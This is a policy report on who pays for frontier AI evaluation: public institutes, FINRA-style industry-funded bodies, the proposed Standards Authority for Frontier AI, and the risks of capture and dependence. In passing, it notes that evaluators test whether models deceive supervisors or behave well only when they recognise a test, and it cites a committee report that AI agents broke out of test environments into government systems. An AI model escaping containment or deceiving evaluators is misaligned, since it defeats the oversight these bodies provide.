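# Industry Funding and Market-Rate Pay for Government-Linked AI Evaluation Bodies

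## Who tests advanced AI models, and who pays for it now

An AI evaluation body tests AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour and reports what it finds. It mainly tests frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, which are made by a few companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Some evaluation bodies are government-linked, meaning a government runs them, supervises them or authorises their work. Others are private charities or firms, and the AI companies also test their own models.

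Governments find this work hard to staff. Most of the people who can do it work for the companies whose models need testing, and few civil services can offer market-rate pay, meaning salary, bonuses and shares close to what an AI company would give the same person. In 2026, several AI executives and some US officials backed one remedy, a testing body supervised by government and funded mostly by the industry. Critics reply that evaluators funded by the companies will come to depend on them.

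### What testing a frontier model involves

An evaluation starts with a question about what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it could help a novice produce a dangerous pathogen, whether it can break into a well-defended computer network on its own, or whether it deceives the people supervising it. Evaluators turn the question into tasks. For the network question, they might build a mock company network, plant weaknesses in it, give the model hacking tools and count how often it breaks in over many attempts. It is harder to decide whether a failure shows a real limit or only a badly written instruction, and whether the model behaved well because it recognised a test.

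Few people have both kinds of knowledge needed to design such a test, which are how to get the most out of a model and the field being tested, such as virology. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expect talent to be the scarcest resource for any new evaluation body, because so much of the expertise is now in private companies. Two of them have seen the problem in government, Nguyen as chief AI officer of the National Security Agency and Tabassi as chief AI adviser at the federal standards institute.

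Computing power is the next large cost. A model working as an agent on a long task can occupy expensive chips for hours, and testers have to repeat each task many times to get meaningful results. They also need to run the model in sealed systems. AI agents have broken out of test environments and accessed government systems, according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. These costs recur because models change after testing and old tests become too easy, so a result from the spring may be a poor guide to the version on sale in the autumn.

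Testing a model before release requires access as well as money. An unreleased model exists only on its developer's computers, so the developer has to open it to outsiders, sometimes with the safeguards switched off. This takes engineers and lawyers on both sides. It also takes serious security, because a body with early access to every company's models would be, in the judgement of Nguyen and colleagues, among the world's most valuable targets for spies. At present each company grants access at its own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time, so even a well-funded evaluator can be refused.

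### The bodies that do the testing

The UK has the largest government effort. In April 2023 its government announced an AI taskforce with £100 million of public money, according to Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members*. The taskforce grew into what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), which is funded by taxpayers and pays less than the private sector. Over the two years to autumn 2026, the institute grew from dozens of staff to hundreds, according to CAIF, a charity that had just hired one of the institute's strategists as chief executive. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, and count similar organisations in ten other countries.

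However, AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe it as relying on the companies' goodwill, and in November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers over model access as a gap. The institute has not asked to become a regulator. Its staff wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that they were not seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

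Its American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department, and Congress funds it. It was called the US AI Safety Institute, then CAISI, and since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Non-profit evaluators rely mostly on donations. The best known is METR, a research group in California that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks without help. It has historically taken no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though companies have given it model access and computing credits. Donations can be scarce. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how well developers manage risk, told prospective donors on the funding site Manifund that it would spend its next $300,000 partly on hiring machine-learning researchers and partly on putting its executive director on the payroll. Commercial testing firms usually charge the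 developer.

The AI companies' own testing teams face the fewest practical obstacles. They offer market-rate pay because their employers set the market rate, they use their employers' chips, and they can test a model while it is still in training. Their weakness is that their employer also wants to sell the model. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also funded outside work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Together with several philanthropic partners, they committed more than $10 million to a fund for independent safety researchers, according to The Decoder's *AI Safety gets a push from Chris Meserole*. That was a small sum for four such companies, and they had no obligation to renew it.

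### How US federal pay works

Most white-collar employees of US federal agencies earn salaries on the General Schedule, a national scale of 15 grades with ten steps in each. The job determines the grade, and the steps mostly reward years of service. The government adds a supplement in expensive areas, but the law caps the total at the salary for Level IV of the Executive Schedule, a separate scale for senior appointees. That cap is about $197,000 in 2026. In San Francisco, where many AI researchers live, an employee in the top grade reaches the cap within the first few steps and gets no further raise until the cap goes up. Agencies can't offer shares, but they can add recruitment and retention bonuses, though for most employees a second cap, about $253,000 in 2026, limits their total pay for the year.

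Congress set the pay ceiling and can change it. It has exempted some agencies from the General Schedule, including the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. It has also created special pay authorities for technical jobs that are hard to fill.

The federal pay ceiling applies to government employees and does not cover the staff of a private organisation, even one that does public work under an agency's supervision. The usual example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit corporation that oversees US securities brokers. Its employees are not civil servants, Congress does not approve its budget, and its senior staff earn well above the federal ceiling. A similar body for AI could pay engineers whatever its income allowed.

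These proposals often combine industry funding with exemption from the government pay scale, but either can exist without the other. The Food and Drug Administration collects fees from drug makers, and its staff remain federal employees under federal pay rules. A government could also use taxes to fund a private body that sets its own salaries.

### Self-regulation, levies, capture and dependence

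A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private body, funded by the firms in an industry, that writes and enforces rules for them. One example is FINRA. A brokerage that wants to deal with the US public generally has to join FINRA, pay its fees and accept its inspections and fines. FINRA is a supervised SRO, meaning that it answers to a government agency, in this case the SEC, which gives it its authority. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) says the SEC "essentially farms out oversight" to FINRA.

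A levy is a compulsory charge on firms in an industry that pays for the body overseeing them. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is funded by a levy. Every firm it authorises must pay an annual fee, even if the firm dislikes the authority's decisions. The 2023 safety fund relied instead on voluntary donations, which its donors were free to stop.

A regulator or evaluator is captured when it serves the industry it oversees rather than the public. A standard American case is the Minerals Management Service, an agency that collected royalties from oil companies. In 2008 government investigators found that some of its employees had accepted gifts and hospitality from those companies. In the AI debate, people also use "capture" more narrowly, to mean rules that suit the largest firms and shut out their rivals. The second kind can occur without the first, since a testing regime might be strict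 with every model and still favour Google over a start-up that cannot afford the compliance staff.

Dependence means relying on a payer or supplier that could withdraw money, model access or staff. It can lead to capture, but it is milder and much more common. AISI is publicly funded and takes no industry money, but it still depends on developers for access because it cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer agrees.

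### From June to September 2026

On 1 June 2026 the White House issued an executive order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". Khan (2026) recounts in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework the next day, and that a bipartisan draft bill appeared in Congress the same week. Bloomberg's reporters later described what seems to be the same order as a light, voluntary system of review.

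Anthropic's Mythos model had cyber capabilities that alarmed officials and business leaders, and in June the administration imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's best models. The company temporarily disabled two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI then made significant changes to a new model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the measures excessive for the safety problems officials had identified. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* called the two episodes "improvised regulation". That seems fair, because an administration that had publicly resisted anything like a drug regulator for AI was now restricting models case by case, with no settled procedure.

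On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more regular system in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The United States would set up a standards body modeled on FINRA, under federal oversight, with independent technical experts and open-source representatives on its board. Industry would probably have to provide most of the money. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and later the review would become a condition of selling in the United States. Hassabis wanted the body working before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

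Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk all praised the plan, but there was less agreement on the details. Altman favored a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred something like the Federal Aviation Administration, a government agency that could block releases from its first day. The choice affects pay because inspectors at a new federal agency would fall under the federal pay ceiling unless Congress exempted them.

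Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. It would create an independent AI regulator, similar to FINRA, that reported to the SEC. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the plan, and President Trump had not yet seen it. According to the version of the report in Claims Journal, the plan was meant to satisfy both Wall Street firms worried about AI-assisted hacking and technology companies tired of inconsistent treatment, and a powerful new Chinese model, Kimi K3, had made officials hurry. The report did not specify how the regulator would be funded or what the SEC would do with AI companies whose shares did not trade publicly. The second question now matters somewhat less, because Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short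 timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

The supervised version then stalled. The White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but the draft did not win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. It is unclear whether this draft was the Bessent plan in legal form or a competing plan. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had reportedly advised Trump against an industry standards body, Gold (2026) wrote on 14 September in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a fuller account in Chinese, 李 attributes the stall to public opposition from Zuckerberg and from Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. By that account, the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among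 themselves before the government went further.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly called for a slower pace of development on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September. By then, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, had accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them.

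### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 24 September, news broke that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch the group, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

SAFA plans mainly to write standards. It would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices, and certify independent auditors. Whether it would test models itself was still under discussion in September. 李 reports that some members of the working group doubted that the Commerce Department's centre had the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to supplement those resources. The group had not settled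 how the two bodies would divide the work, and it did not expect to include Meta or most open-source developers in the first round of assessments.

The working group considered several people for leadership, including Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June 2026; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the Commerce Department's centre. The companies had approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, but 李 adds that some candidates had not yet been formally contacted.

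Very little is public about SAFA's funding or powers. No budget figure has been reported, and the companies have not explained how they would share the cost or what would happen if one of them stopped paying. When Stan wrote on 28 September, they had not set out any enforcement powers either. This makes the comparison with FINRA weak, because federal law leaves brokers little choice but to pay FINRA and obey it. SAFA would be an SRO with no statute behind it and no agency supervising it. It could hold its members only to what they had agreed to by contract, and their payments would be closer to gifts than to a levy.

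No public reporting up to early December 2026 indicates that SAFA has opened, named a chief executive or published a budget. Meanwhile, in November, California unveiled proposals that include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories, and Representative Lori Trahan released an updated version of a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to Hashim and colleagues.

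## The case for letting industry pay

Hassabis discussed money in only one sentence of his essay. He wrote that funding for the standards body would need to be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry", because the body had to attract world-class technical staff and afford the computing power for large-scale testing. His other plans help to explain the expense. The body would revise its tests often, perhaps every quarter. After an early period of designing them with the companies, it would write its own and keep them secret so that developers could not train their models to pass. That work would require staff about as good as the companies' own.

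Less than three weeks earlier, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* had made a similar proposal for a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. Walker (2026), the company's president of global affairs, described it as industry-backed and federally overseen. FARO would pay competitive salaries to attract technical specialists, according to Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*. The precedents Google listed were FINRA, state bar associations, the American Medical Association and the corporation that oversees the reliability of the North American power grid. The medical association is a weak precedent because doctors join it voluntarily and it doesn't license them.

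The most detailed version comes from Mark Thomas, who was a Harvard law student when he first published it in April in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security. In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) proposed a supervised SRO funded by fees from AI companies, so it could pay market wages, free of government salary limits. He also posted the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk, as *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, and asked readers to help with the details he had left open. By July he had settled many of them. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) estimated that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year.

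Thomas's April article gives an example of how the SRO would work. If a company's new model scored above a set threshold on a test of biological risk, the company would have to run further tests and submit the results before release. Poor results would mean more safeguards or no release. If the company released the model anyway, the SRO could suspend it and impose a fine. If the SRO failed to act, the supervising agency could sue.

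### The argument step by step

The advocates' reasoning has five premises, some of them facts and others predictions.

1. Testing frontier models takes rare skills. This is a fact.
2. People with those skills command very high pay. This is also a fact, although Thomas gives no source for his figure of $1 million.
3. Public pay rules and budgets cannot match that pay. This is a fact about current US law and a prediction about what Congress will do.
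4. The AI industry can match it. The industry's ability to pay is a fact. Its willingness to keep paying is a prediction, unless the law compels it.
5. Government supervision can stop the companies from controlling the body they fund. This is a prediction.

Thomas concedes that Congress could give an ordinary government regulator the same advantages by letting it hire outside the General Schedule, funding it through charges on industry and exempting it from the usual rulemaking timetable. He doubts that Congress would, because it "does not write statutes allowing civil servants to earn $1 million". The record so far supports him. Congress freed the SEC from the General Schedule, but the SEC still caps the pay of its ordinary staff at less than a third of that sum.

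The industry can afford the cost. Paying 200 engineers $1 million each would cost $200 million a year, excluding computing power, and Thomas notes that building frontier models already takes billions of dollars' worth of computing. But companies might not keep paying. Thomas says a full version of his plan needs legislation, because only a statute can make membership compulsory. Until Congress passes one, companies could withdraw.

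The claim about supervision is hard to reconcile with the claim about public pay. A supervisor would need some of the same rare experts whom the government supposedly cannot hire, because it has to judge whether the SRO's tests are any good. The advocates can reply that checking tests takes fewer experts than designing and running them. Thomas would also build the supervisor around the Commerce Department's testing centre, still called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) when he wrote, which already employs some of these experts. These points are plausible, but neither he nor Hassabis estimates how many experts the supervisor would need.

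The argument also depends on higher pay persuading these people to leave the companies, which its advocates mostly take for granted.

### How FINRA raises and spends its money

FINRA oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 people registered to deal in securities. It had operating revenue of $1.66 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). About 60% came from regulatory fees, which firms pay because FINRA oversees them. Another 23% came from charges for particular services, such as qualification exams and reviews of advertisements, and 17% from contract work for stock exchanges and other regulators.

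Formulas determine most of FINRA's regulatory fees. Each firm pays an annual charge on its gross revenue, at rates that vary by tier. It also pays an annual charge for each registered staff member, at a lower rate if it has many, and a monthly fee on its trading. FINRA's board, which includes representatives of member firms and of the public, must approve any new or changed fee. FINRA then files the change with the SEC, which publishes it for public comment. A single brokerage has little room to bargain, and its fees are a small part of the total.

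For 2026, FINRA (2026) budgeted $1.22 billion for operations, $140 million for technology and other projects, and $94 million for one-off costs. It expected revenue of $1.62 billion and planned to put the surplus into its reserves. FINRA's operating budget is a little under 60% of the SEC's budget, which is $2.149 billion for the 2026 fiscal year according to PRIA's *SEC Hikes Transaction Fees to Hit $2.149 Billion Target* (2026). Thomas therefore overstated FINRA's budget in April by writing that it was almost as large as the SEC's.

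When fees bring in more than FINRA expected, it can return some of the money. Its 2025 accounts include $150 million in rebates to member firms. In the same year, a reorganisation and voluntary buyouts reduced its staff from about 4,200 to about 3,700. FINRA presents the fact that its fees were the smallest share of members' revenue in 15 years as good financial discipline, although a critic could ask whether a regulator should be proud of taking a smaller share of its industry's revenue.

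FINRA imposed $77.6 million in fines in 2025, but it plans each year's operating budget as if there would be none and does not consider them when it sets pay. This removes an incentive to fine firms to cover its own costs. An AI body that could fine companies would need a similar rule.

FINRA's executives earn far more than officials at the SEC. Robert Cook, the chief executive, has a salary of $1.1 million and received a bonus of $2.51 million in 2026. The fifth-highest-paid executive earned $1.15 million in salary and bonus. The SEC's *Compensation Overview* lists maximum 2025 pay of $289,400 for ordinary staff and $318,642 for senior officers. Cook's salary and bonus together are about eleven times the maximum for senior officers at the SEC, which supervises FINRA.

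The gap seems much smaller for other employees. In 2024 FINRA spent about $1.1 billion on pay and benefits for roughly 4,200 people, or about $260,000 each. That sum includes pensions, health insurance and probably some payments to departing staff. The average salary was therefore lower, and many FINRA employees' salaries would probably fit within the SEC's pay scale.

For this reason, FINRA is a better precedent for high executive pay than for high pay across a technical workforce. Thomas's $1 million for an AI engineer is close to what FINRA pays its fifth-highest earner. FINRA tries to match market pay and compares itself mainly with financial firms, but admits it cannot fully compete with some of them, particularly because it has no shares to offer. A non-profit AI body would have the same problem and would have to make up the difference in cash.

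### What the SEC can do to FINRA

The SEC has extensive legal powers over FINRA. It must approve FINRA's rules, with limited exceptions, and Thomas notes that it can also add to or delete from them. It requires a majority of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry. It inspects FINRA's budget, governance, pay and regulatory work, and Congress's auditors review how well it does so. Brokers can appeal against FINRA's penalties to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC can also bring its own cases against brokers, even when FINRA does not act.

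The courts require some of this supervision. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a constitutional principle, a private body's rules cannot bind anyone without government approval. Joseph Hoefer of the public affairs firm Monument Advocacy describes a recent test of the doctrine in the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). In 2024 a federal appeals court objected that FINRA could expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the merits of the case. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a district court rejected a broader challenge from the brokerage Alpine Securities.

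Hoefer's advice for AI is to "delegate expertise, not sovereignty". A private body could test models, investigate failures and recommend action, but the government would make the final decision on whether a company may release a model. He would also let any compulsory scheme expire after five years unless Congress voted to renew it.

It is less clear which agency should supervise an AI body. The Bessent plan named the SEC. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) says the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to SROs and oversee them. That seems wrong, because the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission supervises the power grid's reliability organisation, and Thomas lists futures trading and horse racing as further cases. Congress could therefore choose an agency that knows more about AI. Thomas would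 not choose the SEC, which knows how to supervise an SRO but lacks the expertise and security clearances to evaluate a model for cyber or biological threats.

### Other arguments for industry money

One argument is that it is fair for AI companies to pay to have their models' risks checked, because they profit from the models while the public bears much of the risk. FINRA makes a related point when it says it operates at no cost to taxpayers. Thomas's July plan applies the principle loosely. It would charge providers of computing power, so that the fee would also cover foreign and open-weight models running on American computers. The providers would pass the cost on to their customers, many of whom would be using models that pose little danger.

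Fairness is a reason for a levy, but it does not determine who should spend the proceeds. The SEC collects fees on securities transactions to match the budget Congress gives it, and it remains a government agency.

Stable income is another attraction. Both Thomas and Hoefer prefer charges on industry to annual appropriations, which Thomas calls unstable. An evaluation body that competes with AI companies for staff and reserves computing power months ahead would struggle if it had to wait each year for Congress to fund it. Industry fees alone would not solve this, because Congress could still decide how much the body may spend, as it does for the SEC. The body would also need the power to set its own budget, which Thomas would grant subject to the supervisor's approval.

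Even then, an AI body's income might vary. FINRA's income rises and falls with its members' trading. It can get through a bad year because it holds about $2.3 billion in reserves, which it built mainly by selling its stake in the Nasdaq stock exchange. An AI body would start without such reserves.

Advocates also expect an SRO to change its rules faster than a government agency could. Minor changes to FINRA's rules take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. A complete rewrite often takes a few months. Thomas would treat updates to AI tests as minor changes, which would suit Hassabis's idea of quarterly revisions. However, this speed comes from the SRO's legal status, not its funding, so a publicly funded private body could have it too.

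An SRO might also choose not to move this fast. Thomas expects that, without pressure, it would write one set of rules that satisfied the law and then stop. He proposes letting the supervisor demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the SRO's response is inadequate.

Thomas's original concern was competition between AI companies. He points out that Anthropic gave up a safety guarantee because its rivals were moving ahead without one, and that OpenAI cut the time it spent testing models before release. If every frontier developer had to join the SRO and follow the same rules, no company would lose customers by being careful. Companies would also need antitrust protection to agree on such rules, which a statute could provide. This is a strong argument for compulsory membership, but it applies much less to SAFA, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic can organise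 it among themselves and cannot make their rivals join.

The last argument is about political independence. Since the ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the leaders of independent agencies at will. Thomas concludes that the directors of a private non-profit body, whom the president cannot remove, would be better protected from political pressure than the head of any federal agency. This is a good reply to the assumption that public funding guarantees an evaluator's independence. After the improvised restrictions of June 2026, AI companies had reason to want some distance between their evaluators and the White House. The protection would be incomplete, though, because the supervisor Thomas proposes could veto new directors and would have to approve the budget, and the president would control that supervisor.

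### Who backs the idea, and what they would gain

Hassabis briefed the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other AI companies for months before he published his essay. He told Axios that the administration's response sounded "very positive" and that the other leaders broadly agreed with him. Altman, Nadella and Musk then publicly praised the plan, and Bessent helped develop a similar one.

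Altman's and Amodei's calls for testing frontier models support industry funding less than they appear to. Altman would copy the atomic energy agency and Amodei prefers the aviation regulator, but neither is a private body funded by fees from the companies it oversees.

The leading companies would benefit mainly from predictability. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks in June negotiating the release of its models without an established procedure, and OpenAI agreed to restrict GPT-5.6 at launch to partners the government had vetted. A plan like Bessent's would give the leading companies more certainty, according to Claims Journal (2026). They might also get one set of federal rules instead of many state ones. Hoefer cites Colorado, which passed a broad AI law in 2024 and rewrote it in 2026.

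Google could also gain because the new rules might resemble what it already does. Its FARO proposal builds partly on Google DeepMind's safety framework, according to Tech Policy Press. Hassabis also expects companies to enjoy the prestige of having models advanced enough to need testing.

Musk's position is a little different because his company xAI was the only major frontier developer outside the Frontier Model Forum when Thomas wrote in April. Thomas wanted to turn the Forum into the SRO, with a board seat for each member, so xAI would have gained a formal say in a body that its rivals had founded.

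The administration would get a testing programme without asking Congress for most of the money. It could also present the programme as less cumbersome than a new federal commission, which is how Hoefer recommends the idea to conservatives.

These interests make the endorsements weak evidence that the arrangement would be strict. The argument could still be right, since a company can want a rule that also helps the public. Smaller developers had less to gain, and The Straits Times reported that Gomez of Cohere asked "whose interests the rules are protecting".

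### The advocates' reply on capture

Thomas accepts that the industry might capture an SRO, but he argues in his April article that every form of regulation faces this danger, including the present arrangement, in which technology companies influence AI policy through "opaque lobbying". Under an SRO, the companies would propose rules in a formal public process, so the public could at least see what they were asking for. Outsiders could comment, and a government agency could reject or change the result.

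He adds that AI companies would have reason to police one another, because a given rule costs some developers more than others and at least one company will usually want it enforced against its rivals. He is also less worried than many critics that large companies would use the rules to keep out small ones, because compliance would cost little compared with what any frontier developer already spends on computing.

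The reply is partly convincing. A public record of proposed rules would be better than private meetings, and a ban on industry participation would not stop companies from lobbying. But they would probably keep lobbying under an SRO too, since brokers pay FINRA, sit on its board and still lobby Congress and the SEC. An AI SRO would probably give companies another route to influence without closing the existing ones. Every regulator can be captured, but some more easily than others, and Thomas still has to show that a body funded by its members would be no easier to capture than one funded by taxpayers.

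The small number of frontier developers makes this harder to judge. Thomas expects an AI SRO to have perhaps a dozen members. He admits this would concentrate power, but thinks the public and the supervisor could watch a dozen companies much more closely than the SEC can watch thousands of brokers. Hoefer, writing in the Washington Examiner, gives more weight to the danger. He would not let members decide which companies the rules cover, and he wants a federal supervisor that can reject or rewrite the SRO's rules and review serious penalties before they take effect. Thomas would likewise leave the membership threshold to the supervisor and give independent directors a majority on the board.

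## The case that industry money brings dependence

Critics of industry funding can make their case without accusing anyone of corruption. Suppose an evaluator's tests suggest, two weeks before a planned release, that a new model could help a novice produce a dangerous pathogen. The evidence is mixed, and the developer disputes it. The developer also provides a third of the evaluator's budget, which comes up for renewal in the spring. The evaluator's managers know this without being told, and they can choose between "some evidence" and "strong evidence" without lying.

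Testing frontier models involves many such judgements. Outsiders can rarely check them because the tests are secret and the model is unreleased, so an evaluator that resisted the pressure would struggle to prove it. A Lawfare podcast on the Hassabis plan raised this problem in an international context, where allied governments might not accept standards written by a US organisation funded by AI companies.

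Market-rate pay deepens the dependence. At Thomas's figure of $1 million per engineer, 200 engineers would cost $200 million a year. If the companies stopped paying, charities would struggle to replace that money, and a government under ordinary pay rules could not take over the salaries. The engineers' best alternative employers would be the companies they had been testing.

### Who makes the argument

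Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, argues that a self-regulatory organization could be only one part of AI regulation. He fears rules that entrench "a few incumbent players" and reward their investors while the public loses out. Steele was the US Treasury's assistant secretary for financial institutions from 2021 to 2024, according to his profile at the Roosevelt Institute, the progressive think tank where he is now a fellow. The institute's newsletter, *The Art of Evading Regulation* (2026), quotes him as accepting self-regulation only as "a small part of a broader regulatory framework".

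The history of American securities regulation gives this argument some support. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, recounts that the industry's self-regulators left gaps and that Congress responded in 1975 by expanding the SEC's authority. FINRA, which advocates want to copy, is therefore partly the result of government taking power back from private regulators.

Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and scientific director of the non-profit LawZero, objects to Hassabis's proposed voluntary start. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI*, quotes him as understanding the pragmatic case for it but wanting "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. Bengio also wants independent audits of whether companies meet the body's standards. Neither demand rules out industry money, since a body that charged compulsory fees and accepted outside audits could satisfy both.

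Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favoring the brokerages that fund it over the investors it is meant to protect. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. Nader Henein, a technology analyst at the research firm Gartner, said self-regulation would necessarily produce conflicts of interest, and Carmi Levy, another technology analyst, called the Hassabis plan a "self-serving roadmap".

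Opposition also comes from the right. In 2025 the Washington Examiner published an argument for abolishing FINRA and similar bodies, on the grounds that they are opaque and unaccountable and exercise powers that belong in government.

### Withholding money

A company that funds an evaluator voluntarily can refuse to renew its funding, pay late or pay for one project at a time. Late payment can put almost as much pressure on the evaluator as refusal, because market-rate salaries and reserved computing power create large monthly bills. The evaluator's managers may learn to avoid conflict with funders before any of them makes a threat.

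A compulsory levy would remove most of this pressure, because a company that disliked a result would still owe the money. The company could lobby for a lower rate or challenge the fee in court, but both are slow and fairly public.

A levy would still leave the body with a stake in the industry's success. If charges were based on revenue, as some of FINRA's are, a body that kept a popular model off the market would reduce its own income. This pressure would be weaker than a threat from one large payer, and the body could offset it by raising its rates.

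Compulsory fees do not guarantee strictness either. In 2026 FINRA is moving some firms from a four-year to a six-year inspection cycle, according to FinTech Global's *FINRA loosens grip as deregulation push accelerates*. This is part of a wider political push for deregulation, as the title suggests, so FINRA's funding may have little to do with it.

SAFA has no levy to protect it. Unless its founders sign long contracts, any of them could leave after a bad result.

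### The problem of few payers

An AI body would have far fewer payers than FINRA, which has 3,200. Thomas's SRO might have a dozen, and SAFA has three founders. If *n* companies share a budget equally and one leaves, the body loses 1/*n* of its income, and each remaining company must pay 1/(*n* − 1) more to replace it. The table shows this for a $200 million budget.

| Number of payers | Each pays | Income lost if one leaves | Increase in the others' bills |
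|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $66.7 million | 33% | 50% |
| 12 | $16.7 million | 8.3% | 9.1% |
| 3,200 | $62,500 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

If one of three payers left, the body would lose the funding for 67 engineers at Thomas's rate, or the other two would have to pay 50% more, which would give them a reason to leave too. Losing an average member would barely affect FINRA.

In practice, companies would pay unequal shares, which probably makes the dependence worse. FINRA also charges large brokerages far more than small ones, but it spreads its costs over thousands of firms, which no AI body could do. If an AI body based its fees on revenue or computing power, one company might provide half its income.

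A levy would stop a company from leaving in protest, but not from merging with a rival, going bankrupt or giving up frontier development. It would also do little to prevent the companies from acting together. Three companies can easily agree on a common position, and the body would have no other members to balance them.

Thomas replies that rival companies would police one another. This is plausible when one of them cheats, but much less plausible when every company wants the same thing, such as a shorter testing period or a higher threshold for calling a model dangerous.

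### Seats on the board

Companies that pay for a body often expect a say in running it. In *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model*, Thomas gives every member company a board seat. Kahn presumes AI companies would also have seats under Hassabis's plan.

Directors can influence an evaluator without changing any test results. They typically appoint the chief executive, approve the budget and choose between spending priorities, such as research into deceptive models and faster certification. Even a minority of industry directors may determine the board's decisions if the independent members rely on them to explain the technology.

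A levy would not change this, because a law can make companies pay and still let them run the board. The usual remedy is a separate rule about who may sit on the board, such as the SEC's requirement that FINRA have an independent majority. SAFA's founders have no such rule. They were already looking for its first chief executive in September. Someone who owes the job to three companies may know what they want without being told.

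### Choosing what to test

A company can also get a good result by influencing which dangers testers look for, what score counts as dangerous, how hard testers try to draw out bad behaviour and which models count as frontier models. A model can pass every test for biological risk and still be very good at breaking into computer networks.

Both leading proposals would involve the companies in these decisions. Hassabis would have the new body design its early tests with them. Thomas suggested that the companies' research and safety staff could join the technical committees that write audit rules. This makes practical sense because these people know best what a test is likely to miss, but they also know which tests their own employer's models already pass.

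An evaluator's choice of which dangers to test for matters beyond any single model. In *Fear Itself*, Wilkins (2026), president of the Roosevelt Institute, worries that too much attention to existential risk may obscure more concrete and immediate harms to society. If companies persuaded an evaluator to test only for catastrophes, its reports could be honest and still leave out most of the harms that concern her.

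A levy would help because the money would arrive as general income, so a company could not pay only for the tests it liked. But the levy would not determine who sat on the technical committees. SAFA is more exposed to company influence because it plans to turn the companies' own earlier promises into specific practices, which lets its founders choose much of what is assessed as well as help design the assessments.

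### Model access and computing credits

An evaluator with a secure income still depends on the developer for a model to test. The developer decides when to provide it, which version to provide, how long access lasts and which safeguards are switched off. An evaluator given five days of access instead of thirty can make fewer attempts at each task, so it is less likely to find a rare but dangerous behaviour. The developer can blame short access on a busy release schedule, so after a harsh report the evaluator may reasonably worry about how much time it will get with the next model.

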